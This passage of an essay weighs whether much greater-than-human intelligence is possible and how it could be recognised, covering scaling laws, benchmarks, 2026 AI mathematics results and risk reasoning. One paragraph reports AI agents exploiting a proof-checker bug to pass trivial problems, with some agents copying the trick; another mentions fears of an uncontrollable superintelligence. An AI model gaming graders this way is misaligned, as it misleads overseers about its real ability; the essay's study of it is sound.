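The theorems also imply that there is no best predictor, given unlimited time and memory. For every level of complexity, some predictor can learn sequences of that complexity, so if a human brain is equivalent to some finite program, another program can learn sequences that the brain never could. But this has little practical importance. Legg proves that a single short but extremely slow program can eventually learn any sequence whose nth digit takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute. The sequences that require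 complex predictors are harder to compute than that, and for the 100th digit, 2ⁿ is already about 10³⁰ steps.

### Would we recognize it?

A single example settles the question only if people can recognize it. Suppose that testers always recognize a real success but mistakenly announce one after 5% of failed attempts. If you start out 80% confident that intelligence can be substantially improved, and each attempt has a 10% chance of success if it can, an announcement should raise your confidence to only 92%. If a second, independent test with the same error rate confirms the result, your confidence should rise to over 99%.

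The best-known test of machine intelligence would not show whether intelligence can be substantially improved. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing declined to define thinking and replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and tries to tell which is which. A machine must resemble a person to pass, so one that could instantly multiply ten-digit numbers would have to hide that ability.

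Genewein and colleagues call the general difficulty the evaluation problem. AI systems now quickly reach top scores on new tests. Once a system is better than people at a task, its developers can no longer grade it by comparing its answers with human ones. Nobody knows how to design a practical test of general intelligence above the human level, as opposed to a test of several separate skills. Developers could set open-ended goals such as scientific progress, but they might wait a long time for each result.

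A system may exploit a fault in an automatic grader instead of solving the task. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 case study by Paglieri and colleagues in which a group of AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one. Some agents copied the method, while others reported the cheating to the group and tried to alert the organizers. The checker's results alone would have overstated the group's mathematical ability.

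Fortunately, it is often much easier to check an answer than to find it. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that

2⁶⁷ − 1 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287

He reportedly spent three years of Sundays finding the two factors, but anyone can check the multiplication by hand in an hour. Other proofs can be long and hard to follow, but software can check each line of a proof written in a formal language. In 2026, people and AI systems wrote many machine-made proofs in such languages.

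The rules of a game determine who won, so a spectator who could never have thought of AlphaGo's 37th move against Lee Sedol can still see the result of the match. If two players are equally good and there are no draws, the chance that a particular one wins twenty games in a row is about one in a million.

Forecasts are easy to score too, but the scoring takes longer. In the earlier example, each event has a 70% chance, and one forecaster says 70% each time while another says 80%. It would take roughly 340 events for the better forecaster's expected lead to be twice the typical effect of luck. Larger differences in skill would show up sooner, but we would still have to wait until 2040 to score a forecast for that year.

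Ganguly (2025) argues in *Dual Computational Horizons* that a system can't in general work out how far ahead its own predictions will stay accurate. The proof is only an outline, but even if it were complete, other people could still check the system's predictions against what happens.

Answers are hardest to check when good and bad ones look alike for years, or when people disagree about what counts as good. A better economic policy or a better argument in ethics might look like a mistake to a judge who understood the subject less well than its author. So we might be unable to tell how far a system was above us, or whether it was above us in everything. But we could recognize a substantial improvement without knowing either. We would have good evidence of one if a system proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove, designed better engines, chose drugs that succeeded in trials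 and beat the best forecasters for several years.

### Questions that people settled without building anything

For centuries, inventors proposed machines that would run forever without fuel. In 1775 the French Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine such proposals, about seventy years before physicists established that energy is conserved. Because that law applies to all machines, nobody has to build a perpetual motion machine, or even find the mistake in its design, to know that it won't work.

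Nobody has found a comparable law that would stop minds from being much more intelligent than ours. The known limits from physics and logic apply to every mind, but they are either far above the human level or still allow some minds to be much better than others.

Flight is the standard example of an existence proof. Birds showed that something heavier than air can fly long before people built aeroplanes. Human brains similarly show that a physical object can have human-level intelligence, but they don't show that one can be more intelligent than that.

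Supersonic flight is a closer comparison. No bird flies faster than sound, and at the start of the 1940s no aeroplane had done so in level flight, but rifle bullets did. Engineers copied the shape of a bullet for the Bell X-1, which broke the sound barrier in 1947. Today's chess programs are a little like those bullets. They show that a machine can far surpass people in one kind of thinking, but a generally intelligent system has to do much more than a chess program, just as an aeroplane has to do much more than a bullet.

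### Calculating whether the sky will burn

The physicists who built the first atomic bomb worried that the explosion might make the air so hot that nitrogen nuclei would fuse, releasing more heat and spreading the reaction around the world. They couldn't safely find out by setting off a bomb. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, calling such a reaction "the ultimate catastrophe". He said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind.

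They answered the question by calculation. Fusion adds energy to a region of hot air and radiation removes it, so the reaction can spread only if the air gains energy faster than it loses it. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote up the argument in 1946, a year after the first test, and the wartime reasoning was probably similar. Where they didn't know a quantity, they chose a value that exaggerated the danger. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin was smallest at around 100 billion degrees, where the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains, but the bombs of the time couldn't heat enough air to that temperature.

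Even so, the three physicists recommended further work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support. In 1979, two scientists at the Livermore laboratory calculated that igniting the oceans would require both 20 times as much heavy hydrogen as the oceans contain and a bomb of 20 million megatons.

This case shows that people can answer a question about something unprecedented without trying it. It was unusually favourable, though, because physicists already understood the relevant forces well and had only a few reactions to consider. A calculation about intelligence would have to cover every possible way of thinking, and nobody has a theory that does this.

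### When the calculation may be wrong

Any such calculation could contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert who calculates the probability of a disaster is really giving the probability if the argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument is sound. The overall probability is then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

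Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. Its argument looks solid, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that it contains a serious flaw. If it does, the chance of disaster is one in a thousand. The overall chance is then slightly above one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if every paper were scrutinized as closely as those in the top journals. Experts also make mistakes when lives depend on the answer. In 1954, designers at Los Alamos expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to release 4 to 8 megatons. It released 15 because they had not accounted for reactions in one kind of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

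Ord and colleagues' main example is the risk from particle colliders. Before physicists started up a collider at Brookhaven in New York, they estimated that the risk of it producing a kind of matter that could destroy the Earth was less than two in a billion per year. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far larger than the risk they were estimating. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw. The argument relied partly on the fact that the Earth still exists, but observers on any planet would find that their planet still exists, since nobody is left to observe a destroyed one. Their corrected estimate was even lower, less than one in a trillion per year.

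Extremely small probabilities should therefore make us suspicious. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the particle physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference in Oxford. If his argument had only a one-in-a-trillion chance of being flawed, and a flaw meant only a one-in-a-trillion chance of disaster, the overall probability would be about 10⁻²⁴, which is still ten thousand trillion times larger than 10⁻⁴⁰.

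Calculations can still be useful, because a second argument that doesn't depend on the first can greatly reduce the uncertainty. If each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are is one in a million. The 1979 calculation was something like a second argument about whether the atmosphere could ignite, though it relied on much of the same physics as the first.

The same formula applies to arguments that much greater intelligence is impossible. Suppose an argument for a ceiling at the human level seems conclusive, but we think there is a 5% chance that it contains a mistake. If we would otherwise give greater intelligence a 50% chance, we should still give it a 2.5% chance. The figure for perpetual motion is far lower, because physicists have tested the conservation of energy in many ways.

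### A test that might be dangerous

The Wright brothers could test their ideas by flying because a crash endangered only the pilot. Many AI researchers fear that a system far more intelligent than people might pursue its goals in ways its designers didn't intend, and that nobody could stop it. If they are right, building such a system to find out whether intelligence can be substantially improved could leave nobody able to use the answer.

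Indirect evidence is worth more when the direct test is dangerous. Suppose a new system has a 90% chance of being safe and bringing a benefit of 5 units, and a 10% chance of being dangerous. Before building it, people can run a study that correctly classifies a system as safe or dangerous 90% of the time.

| If the system is dangerous, it costs | Build without a study | Build only if the study finds it safe |
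|---|---|---|
| 5 units | +4.0 | +4.0 |
| 100 units | −5.5 | +3.05 |

When the possible loss is small, the study adds nothing, and people might as well build the system and see. When the loss is large, building without a study is worse than not building, but doing the same imperfect study first makes the project worthwhile. People deciding whether to build don't need certainty, even if building the system is the only way to get it.

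The example depends on the study being relevant to the danger. Someone who knew that a much more intelligent system is possible still wouldn't know whether a particular one is safe, though they would have a reason to find out.

### Who has to prove what?

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He thinks people who dismiss the danger should have to meet a much higher standard of proof than those who warn of it. Emergency doctors already reason this way. They admit many patients with chest pain who turn out to be healthy, because sending home someone with a heart attack is a much worse mistake. Criminal courts have an unequal burden of proof for the same reason, but theirs protects the defendant.

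Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. In January 1986, engineers warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals in its rockets fail. NASA officials objected to a delay, managers at the engineers' company approved the launch despite the warning, and all seven people on board died. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, told the investigators that he and his colleagues had had to prove that the launch was unsafe. NASA's managers had aimed for a risk of one in 100,000 per launch, while its engineers put the actual risk at about one in 100.

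Price suggests commercial aviation as a very rough guide to the acceptable risk from a technology that might kill everyone. There are about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, so the risk per flight is around one in ten million, and he thinks we should accept no more than that.

One objection to Price is that anyone could stop any project by describing a terrible enough disaster, a problem philosophers call "Pascal's mugging". Price answers that we have to rely on the expertise of the people giving the warning, and that researchers' probabilities for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Ord and colleagues answer that we can't completely rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world, but not dropping it seems just as likely to, so the two possibilities cancel out. Their reply doesn't settle the case of advanced AI, because people can describe plausible ways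 that building it would cause great harm and plausible ways that it would prevent great harm.

Price's comparison with aviation also leaves out the harm that waiting could do. Genewein and colleagues report the argument that limits on progress could delay advances in medicine, climate science and productivity, and that this delay might itself destabilize societies. About 60 million people die every year. If a one-year delay held up treatments that would have prevented 1% of those deaths, about 600,000 more people would die. Counting only people alive today, the delay would still prevent more deaths than it caused, in expectation, if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by more than about one in 13,000. That threshold is low, but it is almost 800 times higher than Price's.

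Thorstad's demand for very strong evidence is compatible with Price's principle, though it might seem to put the burden of proof on the people giving the warning. Thorstad is talking about when to believe something, and Price about when to take precautions. People buy fire insurance without believing that their house will burn down. Price's principle is only a reason to take smaller estimates of the danger seriously, not to raise our estimate.

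A ceiling near the human level would be reassuring because a system that can't far exceed people is less likely to overpower them, although less capable systems could still do great harm. But anyone who relies on a ceiling for safety has to consider the chance that there isn't one. Suppose someone is 95% sure there is a ceiling and thinks that without one there would be a 10% chance of everyone dying. The overall risk is then at least 0.5%. Even if a year's delay led to 600,000 deaths, it would be justified if it removed just 1.5% of that risk, for example because researchers used the time to make the system safer. If nobody used the time to reduce the risk, the delay would cause those deaths without making anyone safer.

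## What can be learned from weaker systems

Researchers can study existing systems for evidence of whether a far more intelligent one is possible, without having to build it. They have fitted curves to these systems' errors, followed their scores over time, given them longer to think, and tested whether they can discover things that nobody told them. A weaker system can't show directly what a stronger one would do, so each method needs a further argument to connect its results to stronger systems, and sometimes that argument fails.

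### The floor in the scaling law

A language model gives each possible next token a probability. If the token that actually follows had a probability of p, the model's loss on it is −ln p, which is 0 for a correct prediction made with certainty and about 2.3 for a probability of one in ten. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They found that the average loss L was close to

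L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model), D is the number of tokens in the training text, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. The last two terms shrink towards zero as the model and the text grow, but E stays the same, so it estimates the irreducible error. Hoffmann and colleagues found a value of 1.69. A model with that loss would be about as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among 5.4 equally likely tokens, because e^1.69 is about 5.4.

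In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues recovered the data from a chart in that paper, fitted the same formula again, and got a floor of 1.82, or about 6.2 tokens. The two fits predict similar losses, 1.937 and 1.974, for DeepMind's model Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of training text. But the predicted loss is 0.247 above the floor in the first fit and only 0.157 above it in the second, so the first fit implies over 50% more room for improvement. A small change in the fit can move the floor this far because no model in the data was near it.

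The floor measures how varied the text is, so even an exact value wouldn't be a limit on capability. A model trained on records of amateur chess can't predict exactly which move the next amateur will choose, but this doesn't limit how well it could play. A different collection of text would also have a different floor.

Average loss can also barely change when a model gets much better at the tokens that matter most. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a hard question, and a better model raises the probability of the right answer from 1% to nearly 100%. Its loss on those tokens falls by 4.6, but its average loss falls by less than 0.0005. The two models would look the same on a graph of losses, although only the better one can answer the hard questions.

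Developers also no longer train models only to predict text. Genewein and colleagues report that later stages, in which models practise on tasks and get rewards for success, have started to use at least as much computing power as the original training. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Devvrit Khatri and colleagues fitted S-shaped curves to this kind of training. The curves had upper limits, and the researchers could predict the later part of a long run from its beginning. However, some training methods had higher limits than others. The limits therefore applied to particular training methods, and people raised them by finding better methods.

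### Trends, and tests that run out

A growth curve can also show no sign of a ceiling that exists. Ord notes that exponential growth is often the start of an S-curve, and that the two are very hard to tell apart until the quantity gets near its limit. Suppose something that would double every year without a limit follows the simplest S-curve. At 1% of the limit, it grows only 1% more slowly than it would without one, a difference nobody could detect in noisy data. Yet it reaches half the limit less than seven years later. Steady progress is therefore good evidence that no ceiling is very close, but there may still be one further off.

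Epoch AI, an organization that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single Capabilities Index. It gives each model a capability C and each test a difficulty D and a steepness s, and chooses the values that bring

1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

as close as possible to the scores that the models actually got. This lets Epoch compare two models that never took the same test, provided that other models took both. The index rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025, and then to 167 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 10 points a year over the first period and 16 over the second. The unit is arbitrary, so we can't conclude that intelligence itself is growing faster. But if there had been a ceiling just above GPT-5, later models could not have kept beating it on so many tests.

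METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI systems, uses a unit that is easier to understand, the time a task takes a skilled person. It times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half of the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, though METR later found an error that had inflated recent values by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours.

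METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. If it kept using the same tasks, every later model would get about the same result, and a graph would seem to level off at 16 hours even if the models kept improving. The measurements are also based on how long people take to do the tasks, so they can't rank systems on tasks that no person can do.

Mistakes in a test can create a false ceiling well below the maximum score. If the answer key is wrong for a third of the questions, a perfect physicist will score about 67%. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* describes a 2026 study in which researchers at Yale and elsewhere reviewed 250 AI answers that had been marked wrong on physics tests. Only 12 contained physics errors. The rest had been marked wrong because the question was ambiguous, the reference answer was wrong or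 the grader rejected a correct solution. On one test, a leading model's score rose from about 32% to 94%. The two scores aren't quite comparable, because the researchers dropped some of the questions and gave the model four attempts at each of the others. Even so, the 32% score greatly understated what the model could do.

Some researchers have tried to design tests that don't top out at human ability. Hector Zenil of King's College London and his colleagues ask models to find the short program that generates a sequence and to predict how the sequence continues. They can make the sequences as complex as they like, so a system's score could keep rising long after it surpassed people's. In Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), Zenil says that newer models did worse on this test than older ones, and suspects that developers are tuning their models to tests based on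 human abilities.

If Zenil is right, rising scores on other tests exaggerate how much more intelligent the models have become. But some newer models have also solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades, which is hard to explain by tuning for a test. It seems more likely that his test measures one ability and that developers have been improving others.

### More time and more copies

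Researchers can also imitate a more intelligent system by giving an existing one more resources. *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) reports a test of this with o1, an early model that reasons at length before it answers. On a difficult mathematics contest for American school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems in one attempt. When it tried each problem 64 times and gave its most common answer, it solved 83%, making about a third fewer mistakes. When another program picked the best of 1,000 attempts, the score rose to 93%, with nearly three quarters fewer mistakes than in one attempt.

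Bradley Brown and colleagues found larger gains in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) when they gave a model 250 attempts to fix each of several hundred faults in real software. The model fixed 56% of the faults at least once, compared with 15.9% when it had a single attempt. These gains were useful because automatic tests could identify the attempts that worked. On problems without such a check, the usual ways of choosing an answer stopped improving after a few hundred attempts, even though the share of problems with at least one correct answer kept rising.

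Even with a perfect way to check answers, more attempts eventually stop raising a model's score. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each problem in one half of a test and no chance of solving any in the other half. Its expected score is 5% with one attempt per problem, 33% with ten, and 50% with a hundred. Running more copies of the model can't raise the score above 50%, but a better model might have some chance of solving the other half. Genewein and colleagues think that the performance of today's models levels off fairly quickly as they get more thinking time, and that more thinking time alone wouldn't take a human-level system far beyond people.

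Organizing the copies into a team can help or hurt, depending on the task. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Yubin Kim and colleagues compared teams of AI systems with single ones. In financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, the best kind of team did about 81% better than a single system. In a planning task where each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did worse, by 39% to 70%.

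All these experiments test speed and collective improvement, because the model's parameters stay the same and only the amount of thinking changes. They can't tell us what a system with better ideas would do. There is a way to turn extra thinking into better thinking, though, which Google DeepMind used in AlphaZero, its program for chess, Go and shogi:

1. A neural network suggests promising moves, and a search looks ahead from each of them. The move that the search chooses is usually better than the network's first suggestion.
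2. Further training teaches the network to suggest the searched move straight away.
3. The improved network now plays better without any search, and a search that starts from its suggestions finds better moves still.

Repeating these steps took AlphaZero from random play to far above human level. Genewein and colleagues suggest that developers could improve language models similarly, by training each model on the best results of its predecessor's long thinking. The method is most likely to work where a computer can tell good results from bad ones, as it can by checking who won a game. In other fields, a model might only learn its predecessor's mistakes more thoroughly.

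In a few cases, long thinking has produced new science. The Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) describes how the physicist Andrew Strominger brought OpenAI a problem about gluons, the particles that hold atomic nuclei together, which he and his colleagues had failed to solve. One model proposed an answer, and another proved it after running for 12 hours. The physicists then spent a week checking it by hand. Strominger said they might have found the trick themselves the next day, or never. Nobody reported whether one hour of thinking would have been enough, so the case is better evidence of what the model could do than of how much the extra time helped.

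### The results of 2026

A narrow system that beats people at one task is a partial existence proof, as chess programs are. By the end of 2026, general-purpose models had produced several results that might count for more:

| Test | Earlier best score | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3, harness with OpenAI's memory features | – | 99.9% |
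| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% |

ARC-AGI-3 comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to test how efficiently systems learn. It puts a system into small game-like environments without instructions, and the system has to work out the rules and the goal. The model and the test exchange information through software called a harness. The foundation reports both of Astra's scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). It treats the lower one as the fair comparison with other models, because the higher one relied on features that OpenAI had designed for managing what information the model retains.

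The higher score is more relevant to an existence proof, which needs only one system that can do the task. The gap also shows that more than a third of the available points depended on the harness, the software around the model, so a poor harness can cause a low score that looks like a limit of the model. But people solve all of the environments, so even a perfect score would show only that a system had caught up with them. That is consistent with Chollet's view that people are close to the best possible at learning. A system that regularly learned the rules from far fewer moves than the best human players would be evidence against his view.

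FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch's collection of research-level mathematics problems. The two scores in the table aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch found errors in the original 50 problems and replaced them with a corrected set of 43. Astra's score is probably higher than any single mathematician could achieve, since the problems come from many specialities and some would take an expert weeks. But mathematicians wrote every problem and knew the answer, so the test can't show whether a system surpasses the profession as a whole.

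Open problems can test whether a system goes beyond what people already know, because nobody knows the answer beforehand. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) reports that a Google DeepMind system solved nine unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, two of which had been open for 56 years. The system wrote its proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets software check every step. An amateur, Liam Price, used ChatGPT to solve another Erdős problem that was about 60 years old. How impressive these results are is hard to judge, because Erdős posed more than a thousand problems and mathematicians have worked much harder on some than on others.

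OpenAI has made larger claims. On 6 October 2026 it published 722 manuscripts written by a model it had not released. One is on the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, for a special class of shapes. Many come with formal proofs in Lean. OpenAI warns that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026).

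Even when a Lean proof is correct, mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims, and that the result is new and interesting. Until they do, we won't know how many of the 722 manuscripts contain discoveries. More claims have followed, including a reported AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, probably the best-known open problem in mathematics. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) mentioned that proof in November but didn't treat it as established.

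If most of these results hold up, some AI systems already outperform the best mathematicians at solving clearly stated problems. That is still too narrow to count as a substantial improvement in intelligence, but mathematics is a large subject, and success in it is much harder to dismiss than success in chess.

Deutsch could accept all of this because people can still follow the proofs, and Chollet could attribute it to speed and memory. Both replies are consistent with their theories, but neither is a reason to expect machines to stop at the human level.

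Science 2.0 defends a position closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's. A proof settles a mathematical question, but a theory in physics has to agree with observations that nobody has made yet. Physicists already have several detailed theories of quantum gravity and no experiment that distinguishes between them, so even a better theory might not settle anything for decades. For example, in November 2026 the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published 83 pages on an approach to quantum gravity that he had worked out with GPT-6 Astra, using about 400 million tokens. IO+ reports that another physicist found problems in it that the AI had introduced and that the mathematician Peter Woit called it a publicity stunt.

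People who think far more intelligent systems are possible can point to how quickly the scores rose. On ARC-AGI-3, the best score on the standard harness went from almost nothing to 62.7% in about six months, which would be surprising if developers were close to a general limit. But the two tests on which scores reached the top only measure up to roughly human ability, so we can't tell from them how far beyond people the same methods could go.

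### The abstraction barrier

Progress might stop there if systems trained on human writing can only recombine the concepts they find in it, as Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors, suspects. People developed concepts such as force over thousands of years by observing the world, proposing explanations and testing them, while today's models get these concepts ready-made. Lerchner goes further and argues that computation alone can't produce new basic concepts, because only a being with experiences can connect physical reality to symbols.

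If he is right, models may be improving quickly because they are still catching up with what people know, and their progress could slow once they have caught up. Genewein and colleagues call this the abstraction barrier. They list it as one of several possible obstacles, and say it might not hold back large groups of systems.

*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) argues that language models are good at induction (finding general patterns in many examples) and increasingly good at deduction (deriving consequences from premises), but structurally incapable of abduction (proposing a new explanation). Zahavy's example is Einstein's general theory of relativity, which explains gravity as the curvature of space and time. Einstein had very little data that conflicted with Newton's theory, so he can't have found general relativity by looking for patterns. Zahavy thinks a model could have worked out the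 consequences of Einstein's starting assumptions if someone had supplied them.

The argument is about one kind of system. Zahavy proposes a remedy: connecting language models to simulations of the physical world. AlphaZero shows that a program can form new concepts without human examples, since grandmasters have learned ideas from it that people didn't have before. Lerchner could reply that people gave AlphaZero the rules of the game, while scientists have to discover the rules of nature. But AlphaZero still weakens the claim that computation alone can't form new concepts, unless he says that ideas in chess don't count as new concepts.

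One experiment shows that a model can predict well without finding the concept behind the data. Sendhil Mullainathan and his colleagues trained a model on the orbits of many simulated planets that obeyed Newton's law of gravity. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the model learned to make useful predictions but didn't find the law. When the researchers tried to extract a law of gravity from it, they got a different, incorrect one for each planetary system. A model can therefore have a low prediction error by relying on rules of thumb that would fail in a new situation.

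Mullainathan judged a later result more favourably, when an AI system disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Erdős's in May 2026. He called this genuine conceptual progress because the system had introduced small new abstractions instead of just searching through possibilities, though it had still built mostly on ideas already in the mathematical literature. If such systems can introduce small abstractions, the barrier may be a matter of degree, and the evidence so far doesn't show how large a new idea would have to be before they failed to find it.

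### True guesses and false ones

*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) approaches the same problem through statistics. It starts from a 1950s method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If a fifth of the birds you record on a walk belong to species you saw only once, roughly a fifth of the birds you see next will belong to species you haven't seen before. In the same way, the share of facts that appear exactly once in a model's training text is an estimate of how much truth the text leaves out.

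A model whose output matches the statistics of its training data will put about that much probability on statements it has never seen. Earlier work had used this to explain why models invent falsehoods. Uzunoglu and colleagues add that new discoveries must come from the same place. Some unseen statements are plausible candidates, and each of these has a chance of being true that lies between α and β. The number of true guesses for every false one among the candidates then lies between

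α / (1 − α) and β / (1 − β)

If each candidate has between a 10% and a 50% chance of being true, the model makes between one and nine false guesses for every true one. If a fifth of the facts in its training data appear only once, at most 10% of everything it produces (0.5 × 0.2) can be a discovery, leaving aside statistical error. To test the theory, Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models to propose chemical formulas with particular properties and changes to DNA with particular effects. They counted a proposal as a success if it exactly matched an answer that scientists had published after the model's training data ended. Models trained on more facts that appeared only once made more discoveries.

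This bound applies to guesses before anyone checks them, so it isn't necessarily another ceiling. A system that makes nine false guesses for each true one is very useful if a cheap experiment or a proof checker can rule out the false ones. The bound also loosens as a model's output departs from the statistics of its training data, and training a model to find correct proofs may well cause such a departure. The discoveries were new, but they took a familiar form. A new chemical formula, for example, is a real finding that doesn't require a new concept of what a chemical is.

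### Rediscovering relativity

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed the more demanding test of training a model only on text from before 1911 and seeing whether it can come up with general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The experimenters would know the right answer and could be sure that the model hadn't read it. According to NewsNowGR's *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, Elon Musk objected that this is too high a standard for human-level AI, since almost no human could pass. Because so few humans could pass, a model that reliably passed such tests in several sciences would be strong evidence that intelligence can be substantially improved.

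Genewein and colleagues describe a harsher version, in which the model has read only texts from before Newton. They think it highly improbable that such a model could reason its way to general relativity. They are surely right, but no person could have done it either. Scientists took more than two centuries to get from Newton's laws to Einstein's, and they made many new observations on the way. A fair test would compare the model with a community of scientists who had the same information and the same opportunity to experiment.

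Asking an existing model about old discoveries wouldn't work, because it has read about them. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes an experiment in which a fairly small OpenAI model had to choose which of two theories was a genuine reinterpretation of the evidence, as Einstein's was of earlier work on the ether. The model chose correctly 87% of the time when the theories kept their usual names, but did no better than chance when the names were disguised. The one historical case it still got right was relativity, which contains a formula that anyone who has seen it will recognize. The experiment covered only five cases, but the drop is large enough to show that memory can easily be mistaken for insight.

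Two groups have trained models on old text. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model on writing from before 1900 for a project called Machina Mirabilis. He then gave it descriptions of experiments that physicists of the time couldn't explain. Zhang reports that its output once described light as breaking up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. Most of the time the model failed, and its output sounded like physics but didn't explain the experiments.

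This failure is very weak evidence of a barrier, because we wouldn't expect such a poor model to discover relativity. According to its Hugging Face model card, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, it has 3.29 billion parameters and was trained on 22 billion tokens of old text. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, nearly 700 times as many. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tested a version of Hla's model on events from before 1900, and the model answered only 5.6% of the questions correctly by a strict standard.

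The successes are doubtful too. Hla also gave the model Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a falling lift, which was the starting point of general relativity, so he had supplied part of the insight he was testing for. Hassabis's choice of 1911 has a similar weakness, because Einstein published a paper that year arguing that gravity bends light. A reader who already knows quantum theory will also notice the one promising sentence among many bad ones, but a physicist in 1900 would have had no reason to pick it out. A convincing success would require the model to choose its best theory itself and defend it against the others.

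The other model, talkie, is larger. Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford gave it 13 billion parameters and trained it on 260 billion tokens from before 1931. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* describes two problems. Old books exist mostly as scans, and a model trained on machine transcriptions performed only 30% as well as one trained on human transcriptions with the same computing power. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%. Later text also got into the training data, for example through new prefaces to old books, so talkie had information about the Second World War and the United Nations. Zhang adds that it could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s. If a model like this produced a theory from after its cutoff date, it would be hard to rule out that the theory had been in its training data.

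*Introducing talkie* also reports a test that talkie's training text couldn't have prepared it for. Its developers showed it a few short programs in Python, a programming language from 1991, and asked it to write others. When given a function that encodes a message by moving every letter five places along the alphabet, talkie changed the plus sign to a minus to produce the function that decodes it. That is a very small step compared with relativity, and talkie had 100 attempts at each problem. But the developers also trained a second model of the same design on modern text, so they can tell how much of a failure comes from the old text and how much from the size of the model. Nobody has yet done this with a model as large as today's best, and there may not be enough old text to train one.

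*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) suggests artificial worlds as a way around the shortage. Researchers would invent a world with its own simple laws, let an AI system observe it, and see whether the system could work out the laws. They could create as many worlds as they liked, and no old book would contain the answers. But they might build in only the kinds of law that people find natural, which would make the test easier than discovering the laws of physics.

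This method could also help to separate two of the explanations for slow progress. If AI systems learned to find the laws of artificial worlds and to rediscover relativity from old texts, but still produced no comparable advance in physics, the obstacle would probably be physics itself. The remaining laws might be too complicated, or too hard to test with experiments people can afford. If the systems also failed in the artificial worlds, while people given the same observations succeeded, that would be much better evidence for the abstraction barrier than any result from Machina Mirabilis.
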